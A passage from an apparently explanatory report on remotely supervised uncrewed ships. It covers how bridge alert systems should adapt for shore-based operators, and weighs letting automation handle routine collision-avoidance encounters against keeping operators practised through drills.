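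In the wider NTNU experiment, Veitch and colleagues also found that performance fell when decision support was unavailable. An operator who usually has this support may struggle most when it fails, so a centre should test its staffing with the support switched off.

### Alerting that survives a central failure

If a bridge's central display fails, the officer can still hear the alarms on the individual devices. An uncrewed ship also needs a back-up, but nobody is aboard to hear those alarms. It needs a second route for alerts to reach the people ashore and a safe response that it can carry out without them.

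BAM's warning about a lost connection is even more valuable ashore, where a ship with no active alerts could otherwise look the same as one that has stopped transmitting. BAM's rule of removing a disconnected device's alerts from the active list is reasonable on a bridge, where the officer can go and look at the device. A remote operator can't do that, and the last alerts before the link failed may be the best information available, so the display ashore should keep them and mark them as out of date.

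The resolution also allows only one central alert system to be active on a bridge at a time. A ship with a small crew and a remote centre may need one on board and one ashore, and both would have to show the same alerts and who has acknowledged them.

These changes follow from how the equipment works, and the experiments did not test them. Kato's trial assumed that communication failures would last no more than two seconds. Murai lists combining data that arrive with different delays among the skills operators need. A delay would also leave less time to respond. If the tanker's alarm reached the operator a minute late, three minutes would remain instead of four.

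### Should automation handle more events itself?

The case for fewer alerts is strong in simple encounters. In the study by Jose and colleagues, all four officers accepted the proposed manoeuvre in both encounters with a single ship, so asking for their approval took up time without changing the outcome. In the three-ship example, if the coaster and the container ship could avoid other vessels by themselves, the operator could spend the full four minutes on the tanker.

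*Foundation models on the bridge* proposes that when the automation does not fully understand a situation, the ship should raise an alert and then make one cautious manoeuvre, or none if no option looks safe. The operator can override the manoeuvre immediately. It is meant to gain time, much as the students and junior officers did in the experiment by Konishi and colleagues. The aim is to let one operator supervise several vessels, although the evaluation covered only one.

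Even a very cautious manoeuvre can create a hazard. The NTNU ferry first responded by stopping, which put it in the path of the second boat.

The main objection is that operators who seldom have to act will be less practised and less ready when they do. As an invented example, suppose an operator is on duty for 1,600 hours a year and supervises three ships, each of which needs help once in 20 hours. The operator would intervene 240 times a year. If the automation learned to handle 95% of these cases, 12 would remain, or one a month, and they would probably be the hardest. Emergencies are already rare for people in charge of ships. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, the 38 masters who had been called to the bridge in an emergency recalled an average of about 11 such calls in their careers. Between those calls they were navigating and handling ships, whereas a remote operator might only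 be watching.

Drills can make up for much of the lost practice. One simulated emergency a week would give the operator 52 a year, more than four times the 12 real ones. The 2025 review of decision support recommends exercises with poor sensor data, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers. It also recommends that operators demonstrate their competence instead of just completing a course. Judgement may be harder to teach this way. Kato's results suggest that the person who decides on avoiding action may need at least five years at sea, and Konishi and colleagues warn that seafarers who start their careers on automated ships may gain less experience than their predecessors.

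Drills do less for readiness, since a well-trained operator can still be inattentive at three in the morning. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert. The 30-minute trials are only mildly reassuring, and none of these experiments covered a whole watch, let alone months in which almost nothing happened.

Even so, sending operators routine alerts is a poor way to keep them ready. Someone who approves the same safe manoeuvre 200 times mainly practises approving. It makes more sense to let the automation handle encounters it has proved it can manage, and to use some of the time saved for drills and for checking the ships. A company may prefer to assign each operator more ships instead. If automation halves the alerts from each ship and the company doubles the number of ships per operator, each operator gets as many alerts as before.
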